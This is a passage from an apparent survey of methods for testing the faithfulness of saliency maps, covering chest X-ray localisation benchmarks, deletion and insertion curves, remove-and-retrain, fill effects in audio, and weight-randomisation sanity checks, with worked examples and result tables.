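A score of 55% or 88% is hard to judge without knowing how well a person would do. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) measured human performance on ten chest X-ray findings, including enlarged hearts, lung lesions and implanted devices. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings. The human benchmark is the agreement between the two sets of outlines.

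The study compared seven methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion. Each map came from an ensemble of 30 networks. Grad-CAM with the DenseNet121 architecture generally did best, so Saporta and colleagues compared that combination with the radiologists. They included only X-rays on which the network had correctly detected the finding, so its misses did not lower the map's score.

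In the July 2022 version of the study, Grad-CAM's average IoU was 26.6% worse than the radiologists' benchmark (95% confidence interval 18.1 to 35.0%). Its hit rate, measured as in the pointing game, was 29.4% worse (15.0 to 43.2%). The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for IoU. Grad-CAM beat the benchmark on IoU for two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), but was not significantly better on hit rate for any finding.

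Accurate classification did not guarantee accurate maps. The networks detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969, meaning that an X-ray with a device scored higher than one without a device 96.9% of the time. But the maps had an average IoU of only 0.163, and their highest point fell on a device in 35.7% of cases. Some of the poor overlap arises because Grad-CAM's cells are too coarse to trace a thin tube. The networks may also have used clues near the devices. Saporta and colleagues say they can't tell whether the model or the saliency method caused the poor localisation.

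Grad-CAM also fell further behind when a finding was small, had a complex shape or appeared in several places. The ordinary pointing game doesn't show whether a map misses some of those places, because it requires only one hit. *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (2021) proposes a stricter version that divides the X-ray into 49 squares and tries them in order of their average map value, counting misses until every target has been hit. It also notes that a map can have a high IoU if it covers one large target but misses several small ones.

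Other researchers compare maps with where radiologists look. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) found that, on one measure, one model's maps agreed with gaze almost as well as different observers' gaze agreed with each other. The best results came from a version of Grad-CAM that weighted all abnormalities equally, perhaps because radiologists must check for every abnormality, including absent ones. Such a map may predict gaze well, but it does not explain any particular diagnosis.

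More recent tests still use marked X-rays. *MedicalPatchNet* uses Saporta and colleagues' outlines to compare the maps of a new patch-based classifier with Grad-CAM maps of an ordinary network. The maps explain different classifiers, so a higher score could mean that the new classifier relies more on the diseased area, not that its maps are more faithful. *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* uses 10,000 X-rays, half of which contain foreign objects, and also compares maps made before and after training. This is a useful check because a map that is the same for an untrained network can't reflect what the network has learned.

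### When the evidence lies outside the outline

All these tests assume that the network bases its prediction on the object a person marked. Suppose a network uses the object in 70 of 100 photographs and the background in the other 30. A perfectly faithful method would score at most 70% in the pointing game, apart from lucky hits. A program that finds objects without using the network could score 100%, even though its results would hide the network's reliance on the background.

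This may have happened in a case Zhang and colleagues describe, where their map for a sink landed on the faucet. They count this as a failure and attribute it to how often sinks and faucets appear together. But if the classifier learned to recognise sinks partly by their faucets, the map is correct and shouldn't be judged against the box around the sink. Blurring each object in turn, as Fong and Vedaldi did with the jar and the spoon, would test this. If blurring the faucet lowers the score for "sink" more than blurring the basin does, the map marked the right place.

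## Tests that mask the input and rerun the classifier

A person can check one map by blurring a faucet and then a basin. Petsiuk and colleagues automated this idea in two tests, deletion and insertion. Neither test needs anyone to draw a box or outline, so a map that correctly marks the background can also score well.

### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test removes the pixels of a photograph in the order of importance that the map gives them.

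1. Run the network on the complete photograph and record the class probability.
2. Set the next batch of pixels to zero, starting with the most important.
3. Run the network again and record the new probability.
4. Repeat until no pixels remain, and plot the probability against the fraction removed.

The deletion score is the area under this curve. A smaller area is better because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) includes an example from Petsiuk and colleagues in which hiding about 4% of the pixels changed the label.

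The four-region picture from the section on theory shows how the areas work. Its class score is 0.9 if A, B or both are visible, plus 0.05 if C is visible, and D has no effect. If a map ranks the regions A, B, C, D, the score during deletion goes from 0.95 to 0.95, 0.05, 0 and 0. Each step removes a quarter of the picture, and the area of each strip is its width times the average of its two ends:

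0.25 × (0.95 + 0.50 + 0.025 + 0) = 0.369

The table compares this order with two others, using an empty picture as the starting point for insertion.

| Order of importance | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.369 | 0.806 |
| A, C, B, D | 0.581 | 0.819 |
| C, A, B, D | 0.569 | 0.606 |

No order is best in both tests. In the deletion test, it is best to remove A and B first, because the score stays high until both are gone. In the insertion test, it is better to restore C straight after A, because B adds nothing once A is visible. The two tests therefore measure different things, much as the regions necessary for a prediction can differ from those sufficient for it.

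Petsiuk and colleagues use different fills for the insertion and deletion tests. For insertion, they restore pixels to a blurred canvas, which has fewer sharp edges than a plain one. Pixels restored to a plain canvas can form misleading shapes; their example is an oval patch that a classifier might label "balloon". For deletion, they replace pixels with a constant value because blurring a small region often has little effect on the prediction.

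| Method | ResNet-50: deletion | ResNet-50: insertion | VGG16: deletion | VGG16: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

RISE has the best score in every column, but the comparison gave it advantages. It used 8,000 masks on ResNet-50, while LIME used 1,000 samples. RISE also sets hidden pixels to zero when it builds a map, just as the deletion test does. That similarity can't explain the whole lead, because RISE is also ahead on insertion, which uses blur. Its lead over LIME in deletion on VGG16 is only 0.0034, and its score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.0025.

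How spread out a map is also affects its scores. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE had an insertion score of 0.50 on ImageNet, compared with 0.27 for integrated gradients. But integrated gradients did better on deletion, where lower is better, with 0.029 against 0.044. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) suggests that a spread-out map scores higher on insertion because the test restores more secondary evidence early, while a sharp map does better on deletion. Its own method showed this pattern on 1,000 ImageNet photographs when the grid size changed. The paper recommends deletion because the test starts from the original photograph and its first altered pictures stay close to it.

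### Explanation loss for feature-inversion masks

Mishra and colleagues used a simpler test for the masks that they derived by inverting a singing detector's features. They kept only the region that the mask marked, ran the detector again, and counted how often the label changed. With N excerpts, of which N_E change their label, the explanation loss is

E_loss = 100 × N_E / N

If the detector labels four excerpts 0, 1, 1, 0 and the masked versions 0, 0, 1, 0, one label in four has changed and the loss is 25%. The detector's label for the complete excerpt is the reference even when it is wrong, which is appropriate for a test of faithfulness. The measure ignores changes in confidence that don't change the label, such as a drop from 99% to 51%.

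Mishra and colleagues tested about 3,000 random excerpts from the 16 test recordings of Jamendo, a collection of pop music. At a threshold of 0.6, the masks kept about 45% of the spectrogram, and just under 20% of the labels changed. They chose the threshold from the results for these same excerpts, so slightly more labels may change on new ones.

The figure looks less impressive beside the result for full masking, which changed only 60% of the labels. A fully masked excerpt contains only the fill, so if the fill is constant, the detector must give every excerpt the same label. About 40% of the excerpts evidently had that label already. An explanation that keeps nothing would therefore leave 40% of classifications unchanged. The masks raise this to 80%, which means they prevent two thirds of the net label changes that full masking causes.

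Separate results for each label would be easier to interpret, because an excerpt that already has the detector's default label may keep it no matter which parts of the input the mask leaves in. If all the label changes at threshold 0.6 occurred among excerpts with the other label, a third of those excerpts changed.

The most important missing comparison is with random regions of the same area. Keeping 45% of a spectrogram leaves a lot of sound, and singing usually occupies many frequencies and moments. The masks would be informative if random regions preserved only, say, 55% of the labels, but not if almost any 45% of the spectrogram preserved 80%. The random regions should also have shapes similar to the masks, since removing scattered bins and removing solid blocks take away different kinds of information. One way to match the shapes would be to give each excerpt another excerpt's mask,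 which would also test the earlier suspicion that the masks mostly reproduce a template for each class.

Mishra's thesis comes closer to such a control. It repeats the test on 5,868 excerpts with a retrained decoder. Full masking changed 58.41% of the labels, while masking at a threshold of 0.5 kept 56.50% of the bins and changed 15.89% of the labels. Mishra also inverted the masks, so the detector received only the bins the explanation had discarded. This changed about 34% of the labels at the same threshold.

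The marked region therefore preserved the label more often than the rest did, but it was also larger. Even at equal areas, the comparison would be a weak test, because the masks keep bins where the reconstruction is strong and the discarded bins may simply be quieter. A mask that kept the bins where a typical pop song is loudest might also preserve the label more often than its inverse. About two thirds of the labels stayed the same when the inverted masks removed the marked region, so that region was often unnecessary.

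Mishra and colleagues also tested the masks on about 3,500 excerpts from 20 songs in a second dataset, RWC. The masks did about as well as on Jamendo up to a threshold of 0.6. At higher thresholds, the average loss was about 10% higher than on Jamendo, which they attribute to training both the detector and the decoder only on Jamendo. In the thesis, the loss on RWC was 17.69% at a threshold of 0.5, with 51.5% of the bins kept. The masks kept a smaller share of the bins on RWC than on Jamendo, which may explain part of the small increase in loss.

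### Why unfamiliar inputs distort the scores

A photograph with thousands of black pixels, or a spectrogram with most of its bins replaced, is unlike anything in the training data. The class score may therefore fall because the mask removed evidence the network used, or because the network handles unfamiliar inputs badly. This distribution-shift objection applies to every test described so far in this section.

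In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, which lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore contained enough information to classify most photographs, and the original network failed largely because the altered photographs were unfamiliar to it.

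Comparing each map with a random one using the same fill only partly solves the problem. A noisy gradient map removes scattered pixels and leaves speckle, while a smooth mask removes a solid patch. The network may respond differently to speckle than to a patch, even if the map and the mask remove equally important evidence.

### Retraining the network

Hooker and colleagues address this with ROAR (remove and retrain). They compute a map for every training and test photograph, replace the 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels ranked most important with the average colour, and train five new networks from scratch at each level. If accuracy drops sharply, the map must have marked pixels that contained information about the class. Testing one method on one dataset this way takes 25 training runs.

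The ROAR experiments used ImageNet and datasets of food and birds. Gradient maps, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking of pixels. SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient map. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One averages the squares of the noisy derivatives, and the other, VarGrad, uses their variance.

These results show that many maps fail to find the pixels that contain the most information about the class. They are weaker evidence about faithfulness, because ROAR trains a new network instead of testing the one the maps were supposed to explain. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that the test measures how well a method identifies key features of the dataset. For the polar bear classifier that relies on snow, a faithful map marks the snow. ROAR removes it, and the new network learns to recognise the bear instead. Accuracy hardly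 falls, so the faithful map gets a poor score.

Hooker and colleagues use an artificial example to show the difference retraining makes. Each input has 16 numbers, of which only four contain information about the label, but all 16 contain noise from a shared source. They removed the 12 uninformative numbers first, which is the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until they began removing the informative numbers. They count this as a success for ROAR.

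However, the original model probably used the 12 uninformative numbers. Suppose one number is the signal plus noise and another is the noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so a good model gives weight to both. A least-squares fit to all 16 numbers would normally cancel the shared noise in this way, so removing the 12 would harm it. A retrained model can cancel the noise using only the four informative numbers. The test without retraining therefore correctly shows that the original model depended on the other 12, even though ROAR correctly shows that the data does not require them.

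Retraining also lets the network learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. If a map marks every bird exactly, removing the marked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a new network can learn to recognise the outline. The most precise map could then score worse than a vague one.

### The advantage of blurry maps

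Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another bias. They ran ROAR on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs, with two kinds of random mask that contain no information about any network. One removed scattered pixels and the other a single rectangle of the same total area. The table gives the percentage accuracy after retraining.

| Share of the picture removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
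|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.56 | 72.69 | 70.99 | 67.72 | 61.95 |
| One rectangle | 65.86 | 43.84 | 28.15 | 17.05 | 5.33 |

These tests rate an explanation as better if masking the pixels it selects lowers accuracy more, so a meaningless rectangle scores much better than meaningless speckle. Because neighbouring pixels are similar, a network can infer much of what a missing pixel showed from those around it, unless the pixel is in the middle of a large hole.

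Song and colleagues then altered real attribution maps without using either the photograph or the network. They blurred each map, or replaced each value with the maximum in its neighbourhood. Information theory limits what such a step can do. If Z stands for the network and the explanation method, A for the original map, Ã for the altered map and X for the input, then

I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Blurring can remove information about the network from a map but can't add any.

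A small example shows how the score can still improve. Suppose each picture has two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, and the label equals the first pixel. One network's map ranks the first pixel higher, and another's ranks the second higher, so removing the top pixel removes the information needed to predict the label only for the first network. A fixed map that always ranks the first pixel higher reveals nothing about either network, but ROAR gives it a perfect score because removing its top pixel always removes that information.

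In the experiments, blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, and the neighbourhood maximum improved it in 74. The results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth, were inconclusive. The rectangles show that smoothness alone can improve the score considerably. But the improvements don't prove that blurring made every map less faithful, because averaging can also remove noise from a ranking and make its information easier to use.

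This matters for comparing gradient maps with masks, since most masks are smooth by design. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did slightly better in ROAR on CIFAR-10 than the paper's own, more detailed method. Smoothing the detailed maps removed most of the gap. With integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. Smoothness may also explain part of this larger difference, so ROAR alone can't show that extremal perturbations are more faithful.

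### Better fills and missing patches

Another response is to make the altered photographs look less strange. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) proposed ROAD (remove and debias), which fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. This makes the outline of the removed region harder to detect and avoids retraining the classifier.

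Smooth maps still have an advantage under ROAD. When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with it, blurring the maps improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons, and taking the neighbourhood maximum improved it in 76. The centre of a large hole is still hard to fill from its edges, so removing a solid patch destroys more information than removing scattered pixels.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) use the term "missingness bias" for errors that arise when the fill itself influences the prediction. A vision transformer doesn't need a fill because it can leave out the masked patches and process the rest, whereas a convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels.

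In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested a closely related technique, attention masking, which excludes the removed patches from the attention calculation. Their transformer classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They ran the deletion test on 116 scans, using attention masking and three fills: a value darker than any in the scans, a value brighter than any in the scans, and the darkest value in the scan being tested. The table gives the deletion areas for a random ranking and three of the methods, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout combines attention across layers with the derivatives for a class, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the derivatives.

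| Ranking | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With the black fill, all methods score about the same as a random ranking. Someone who used only this fill would conclude that none of the maps contained useful information. With attention masking, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout score far better than a random ranking. Poolpol and colleagues attribute the difference to artefacts that extreme fills introduce.

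They also conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the fill. The evidence is less clear for the two best methods, which change places but have overlapping confidence intervals. They tested one network on one task, and its accuracy was only 57%. Attention masking also doesn't guarantee that inputs resemble the training data, because a transformer may never have been trained on incomplete pictures.

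Poolpol and colleagues found another problem with comparing methods, which is that some maps explain a chosen class while others show what the network responds to in general. When they averaged Grad-CAM maps over all three classes, using absolute derivatives, the deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for random. The deletion test measures the probability of one class, so it favours methods that explain that class specifically. The first stage of Du and colleagues' feature-inversion method would be at a similar disadvantage because it doesn't use a class.

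### No neutral fill for sound

The fill affects explanations as well as tests. In their 2020 study of SoundLIME, Mishra and colleagues explained eight excerpts with each of their five fills. For the first six excerpts, no segment or frequency band was among the three most influential in all five explanations.

Too few samples could have caused some of this disagreement, but with 70,000 samples, all the fills except the smallest value in the dataset gave stable results. Mishra and colleagues then compared the four stable fills on 1,800 excerpts from both music collections and again found that the explanations changed with the fill. Filling with noise often gave explanations that shared nothing with those from filling with zero.

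To decide which fill was best for masked input, one experiment used excerpts with a known answer. Each excerpt was instrumental music with three of its ten segments replaced by singing from the same song. Only 656 excerpts that the detector correctly labelled as singing were kept. A good explanation should identify the three segments with singing.

| Fill | All three correct | At least two correct |
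|---|---|---|
| Mean of the excerpt | 34% | 83.68% |
| Zero | 23.9% | 80.79% |
| Noise | 18.44% | 80.03% |
| Smallest value in the excerpt | 7.16% | 62.65% |

Choosing three segments at random would find all three in 0.8% of cases and at least two in 18.3%, so every fill did far better than chance. But filling with the excerpt's mean instead of its smallest value made fully correct answers almost five times as common. The mean may work well only for this detector and for explanations based on time segments. The test also assumes that the detector relies on the segments with singing, and the detector's predictions may be less accurate for these artificial mixtures, as Mishra and colleagues acknowledge.

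They note that zero does not necessarily mean silence. Logarithmic spectrograms contain negative values, so filling a quiet region with zero can make it louder. Readers therefore cannot tell much about a fill's effect from its name unless they know how the network's inputs are scaled.

In *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of fills on a larger scale, with 1,100 clips and three classifiers that recognise 527 types of sound. When they replaced a whole clip, the classifiers still responded to the fill. One classifier, a transformer, gave "silence" a confidence of 0.608 when the fill was zero. Its top label was "white noise" for 969 clips when the fill was noise, and "mains hum" for 857 when the fill was each frequency's average strength.

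They then examined partial masks. Let v_full be the list of logits for the complete clip, v_fill the list for the fill alone, and v the list for a partly masked clip. The line from v_fill to v_full is the attribution axis, with direction d = v_full − v_fill. The position along this axis is

τ = (v − v_fill) · d / ‖d‖²

which is 0 for the fill alone and 1 for the complete clip. The remaining part of the change, v − v_fill − τd, is perpendicular to the axis. Suppose there are only two classes, the fill gives (0, 0), the complete clip gives (4, 0) and a masked clip gives (2, 3). Then τ is 0.5, as one might expect if half the evidence were visible. But the masked clip has also moved 3 units in a direction that neither the fill nor the complete clip explains.

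Across the classifiers and fills, the perpendicular part averaged between 41% and 77% of the total distance. The two parts are the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, so their shares don't add up to 100%. In the example, the perpendicular share is 3/√13, or 83%, and the share along the axis is 55%. LIME and RISE measure only the score of the chosen class, so they can't detect most of this movement.

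Some of the perpendicular movement is not an error caused by the fill. If a clip contains a dog and traffic, hiding the dog may correctly raise the score for "traffic". The stronger evidence that the fill causes errors is that the movement often had a typical direction for a given classifier and fill. For one convolutional classifier with zero as the fill, the main direction was nearly the same whether a mask kept little or much of the clip, and it accounted for 32.1% of the variation.

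Training on masked sounds can reduce the problem. Two of the classifiers differed only in whether their training included clips with zeroed bands of time and frequency. When the masked regions were filled with zeros, this training roughly halved the within-clip variation in perpendicular movement, from 14.6 to 7.5. It made little difference for the other two fills, so a classifier that has learned to ignore one fill may still respond to another.

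### Grading a mask on its own objective

If a deletion test uses the same network, score and fill as the search for a deletion mask, it largely measures what the search already optimized. This gives the mask an advantage over a gradient map or a feature-inversion mask, and partly explains the high scores of MaRC and SEAMS described earlier.

For the four-region picture, someone could try all 24 orders and report the one with the smallest deletion area, 0.369. Doing the same for insertion would give a different order, with C ahead of B. Each order is optimal for its own test, but neither score is evidence that the order would predict the network's response to other changes.

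This isn't a flaw when the search optimises exactly what the user wants to know, because the highest-scoring mask is then the best answer by definition. The score is misleading when a researcher presents it as independent evidence of faithfulness or uses it to rank methods designed to answer different questions.

Optimisation artefacts make the problem worse. A mask that disrupts the network's output by cutting sharp shapes into the sky can get an excellent deletion score, although the sky played no part in the original prediction. A fair test should therefore change something the optimisation could have exploited, as Fong and Vedaldi did when they applied their finished masks with new fills.

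Changing the fill only partly helps, because some method in the comparison may already use the new one. García-Peguinho and colleagues cite evidence that faithfulness tests favour explanations made with the same fill as the test, and that the choice of settings can produce any desired ranking. They therefore don't grade explanations and measure only how the network's output changes. Researchers who do want a ranking can at least report results for several fills, including some that no method used, and for random masks of the same area and shape.

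Mishra and colleagues' feature-inversion masks are less exposed to this circularity because the decoder learns to reconstruct spectrograms and never receives the detector's output for a masked excerpt. Only the choice of threshold uses the explanation loss. Their 20% loss is therefore more informative than the same figure would be for a mask optimised to preserve the label, though it still needs a comparison with random regions. The second stage of Du and colleagues' method, however, optimises the class probability with a blurred fill, so an insertion test that starts from a blurred photograph would favour it.

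## Controlled tests where the right answer is known

When masking part of an image lowers a class score, the mask may have removed evidence for the class or made the image unlike the training images. Other tests avoid this ambiguity by changing the network or the training data so that researchers know something about the correct map in advance. For example, a network's maps should change if everything it has learned is erased, and when a picture's label depends on only one of two objects, the map should mark that object.

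### Replacing learned weights with random ones

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reports that some attribution maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no classifier, so a map can look convincing even if the method that produced it doesn't depend on the network. The paper's randomisation test directly checks whether a method does.

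1. Compute the map for a photograph using the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the top layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Continue downwards, block by block, until no learned weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 stages. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised one layer at a time and repeated the test on small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Their main measure was the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the pixels in the same order, 0 when the rankings are unrelated and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other.

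| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient map | map changes |
| Grad-CAM | map changes |
| Gradient times input | signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Integrated gradients | signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | almost no change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | almost no change |

Guided backpropagation's failure is consistent with the proof that it approximately reconstructs the input image. Guided Grad-CAM, which uses the guided backpropagation map, also fails.

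Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the table suggests. On Inception v3, it scored close to the two failing methods on one of the other measures, structural similarity (SSIM). Adebayo and colleagues did not test occlusion or learned masks.

### Why the object stays visible

Multiplying a gradient by the input can preserve a picture's outline even if the gradient is random. For example, multiplying four pixels with values (0, 0, 5, 5) by the random gradients (0.3, −1.2, 0.8, −0.5) and (−0.7, 0.4, −0.6, 0.9) gives (0, 0, 4, −2.5) and (0, 0, −3, 4.5). The nonzero products have opposite signs, but heatmaps of their absolute values both highlight the last two pixels. The effect is strongest in pictures such as white digits on black, where most pixels are zero.

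Even the plain gradient can mark edges in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that slides a single 3-by-3 filter w over a grey picture, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. Away from the border, the derivative for pixel (i, j) is

Σ_k Σ_l a_{i+k, j+l} · w_kl

where k and l run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 where the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area, the filter responds in the same way everywhere, so all the pixels have the same derivative. Near an edge, the pattern of zeros and ones changes, and so does the derivative.

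In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network on them. The network memorised the false labels with over 95% accuracy but did no better than chance on new pictures. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a digit.

This last result is weaker evidence against guided backpropagation than it may seem. A network that has memorised a random label for each handwritten digit must still distinguish the images, which differ only in their strokes because the background is black. A correct map for such a network might therefore also mark the digit.

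### Noise scores well, and strong activations survive

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that the randomisation test and a masking test ranked methods differently. Their masking test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, and replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph with blurred patches, one after another. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in this test, although all three beat it in the randomisation test. The masking test has biases, but Binder and colleagues also identify two problems with the randomisation test.

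The first is that noisy maps look sensitive to the network. SSIM multiplies several factors, one of which is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. With both variances equal to 1 and C = 0.01, identical patches give a factor of 1, while unrelated patches give about 0.005. A program that ignored the network and returned new random noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradient maps of ReLU networks resemble noise, which may explain part of their success.

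The second problem is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If these layers do not respond to a lake's smooth surface, nothing above them can respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave out the lake both before and after randomisation. Areas with strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose two equally large groups of activations feed into a neuron with random weights, and every activation in one group is ten times as large as those in the other. By Binder and colleagues' formula, the probability that the weak group contributes more than a positive contribution from the strong group is at most

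1/2 − arctan(10)/π ≈ 0.03

With four times as many weak activations as strong ones, it is still only about 0.06.

Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, many logits stayed close to their old values. A map that changed completely would have been wrong, because the network had changed only in part.

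They conclude that the test can be used to check whether a map depends on the weights at all, but not to rank two methods that both pass. They suggest that randomising from the bottom up might be more informative, because it removes strong activations that would otherwise remain.

### Newer versions of the test

One way around SSIM's preference for noise is not to compare the maps pixel by pixel. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial pictures, uses a version that measures the relative rise in a map's complexity when the whole network becomes random:

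(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

Here ξ measures complexity. If it rises from 2 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. If a map moves across the picture without changing in complexity, the score is 0, as it would be for an edge detector. The study also compares the maps for two classes from the same trained network, which directly tests the class sensitivity that guided backpropagation lacks.

The score may also depend on the network. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) tested Grad-CAM and CRAFT, a method that explains predictions through concepts, at several stages of training. For ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-t, CRAFT's maps became less sensitive to randomisation as the networks became more accurate, but VGG16 showed no clear trend. Grad-CAM's scores were always zero or very small, which is good on the study's scale, but the researchers took this as a sign that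 the measures do not suit Grad-CAM.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains neural networks' weather forecasts, adds two controls. It compares the trained network's maps with those of five randomised networks, and the randomised networks' maps with each other. It also compares both kinds of map with the input. Without these controls, a correlation of 0.3 between the trained and randomised networks' maps is hard to interpret. If the randomised networks' maps also have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, the shared input or architecture may account for all of it.

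*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applies the test to a method that uses masked pictures to explain embeddings instead of class scores. In a bee-and-fly example, shuffling the weights from the top down produced maps whose correlation with the original ranged from −0.10 to 0.28. Shuffling only layer 4 gave a correlation of 0.92, so the map hardly depended on that layer's learned weights. This is only one example, but it shows that a method can be sensitive to some layers and barely affected by others.

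### Planted evidence

A random network may mark the same object as a trained one simply because the picture contains nothing else. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this makes handwritten digits a poor choice for the randomisation test. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures the researchers use to test it, so similar maps may result from the task and not the method. They propose averaging the difference over several tasks:

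Λ(x) = Σ_t (S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)) · P(t | x)

S is the map for picture x, M_t is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of task t given picture x.

They then built tasks in which they knew where the evidence was. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. Guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for this network and a random one, even for a complete digit.

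Another task used pictures of digits with a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added. One network learned to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy. In the examples shown, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both marked whichever object the network had learned to use.

The third task used pairs of small photographs. One photograph came from a group of five classes that included "espresso" and "banana", and the other from a group that included "baboon" and "payphone". Only the photograph from the first group determined the label. After fine-tuning, a ResNet18 reached about 77% accuracy, and both methods marked the espresso but not the baboon. Both methods marked both photographs for a random network and the pretrained network before fine-tuning.

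Yona and Greenfeld conclude that these tests give no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation, but they judged the maps by eye and gave no accuracy scores. The paired photographs also don't test the most serious objection to guided backpropagation, that its maps hardly change with the class. If fine-tuning weakens the network's response to baboons, the baboon can disappear from the map for every class.

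Yang and Kim (2019) controlled the evidence by pasting objects onto backgrounds. The pasted object gives little useful information to a network trained to classify the background, so that network's maps should give the object less weight than the maps of a network trained to classify objects.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) used grids of images in which some cells cannot affect the output, so any attribution to those cells is an error. This is a stronger test than training a network to identify the background and assuming it ignores the object, because the network may still use the object if the two tend to appear together.

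Hesse and colleagues' *FunnyBirds* (2023) uses synthetic birds with removable parts. A researcher can redraw a bird without its beak and measure the change in the class score, instead of covering the beak with a grey patch or blurring it. But a method that works on these birds may still fail on photographs, where parts overlap and the evidence is often spread over many small details.

### Two methods on the same lung sounds

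In *Patient-level validation of a foundation-model pipeline for pediatric lung sounds*, Akbasli and Serin (2026) combined a randomisation test with a comparison of two methods. They trained two classifiers on recordings from children. One separates normal from abnormal sounds, and the other distinguishes normal sounds, crackles, and wheezes or similar sounds. For occlusion, they divided each two-second input spectrogram into 96 patches, replaced each patch in turn with the clip's median value, and measured how much the probability of the correct class fell.

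They then reinitialised each classifier's head, the final layers that turn features into a prediction, and made the maps again. They also compared the original occlusion maps with integrated gradients. The table gives median Spearman correlations over the sounds each classifier labelled correctly (266 for the first and 337 for the second).

| Comparison with the original occlusion map | Normal or abnormal | Type of sound |
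|---|---|---|
| Occlusion after reinitialising the head | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients with the trained head | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Both correlations in the first row are low, so the occlusion maps depend on what the head has learned. But for the first classifier, the occlusion map agreed less with the same network's integrated gradients map than with the occlusion map of a network whose head had not learned the task. Akbasli and Serin advise caution when reading individual maps.

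Low agreement between two methods does not show that either is wrong. In the earlier example with four regions, occlusion credits only C, while integrated gradients mainly credits A and B. The Spearman correlation between their scores is −0.27, although each method correctly measures what it is designed to measure.

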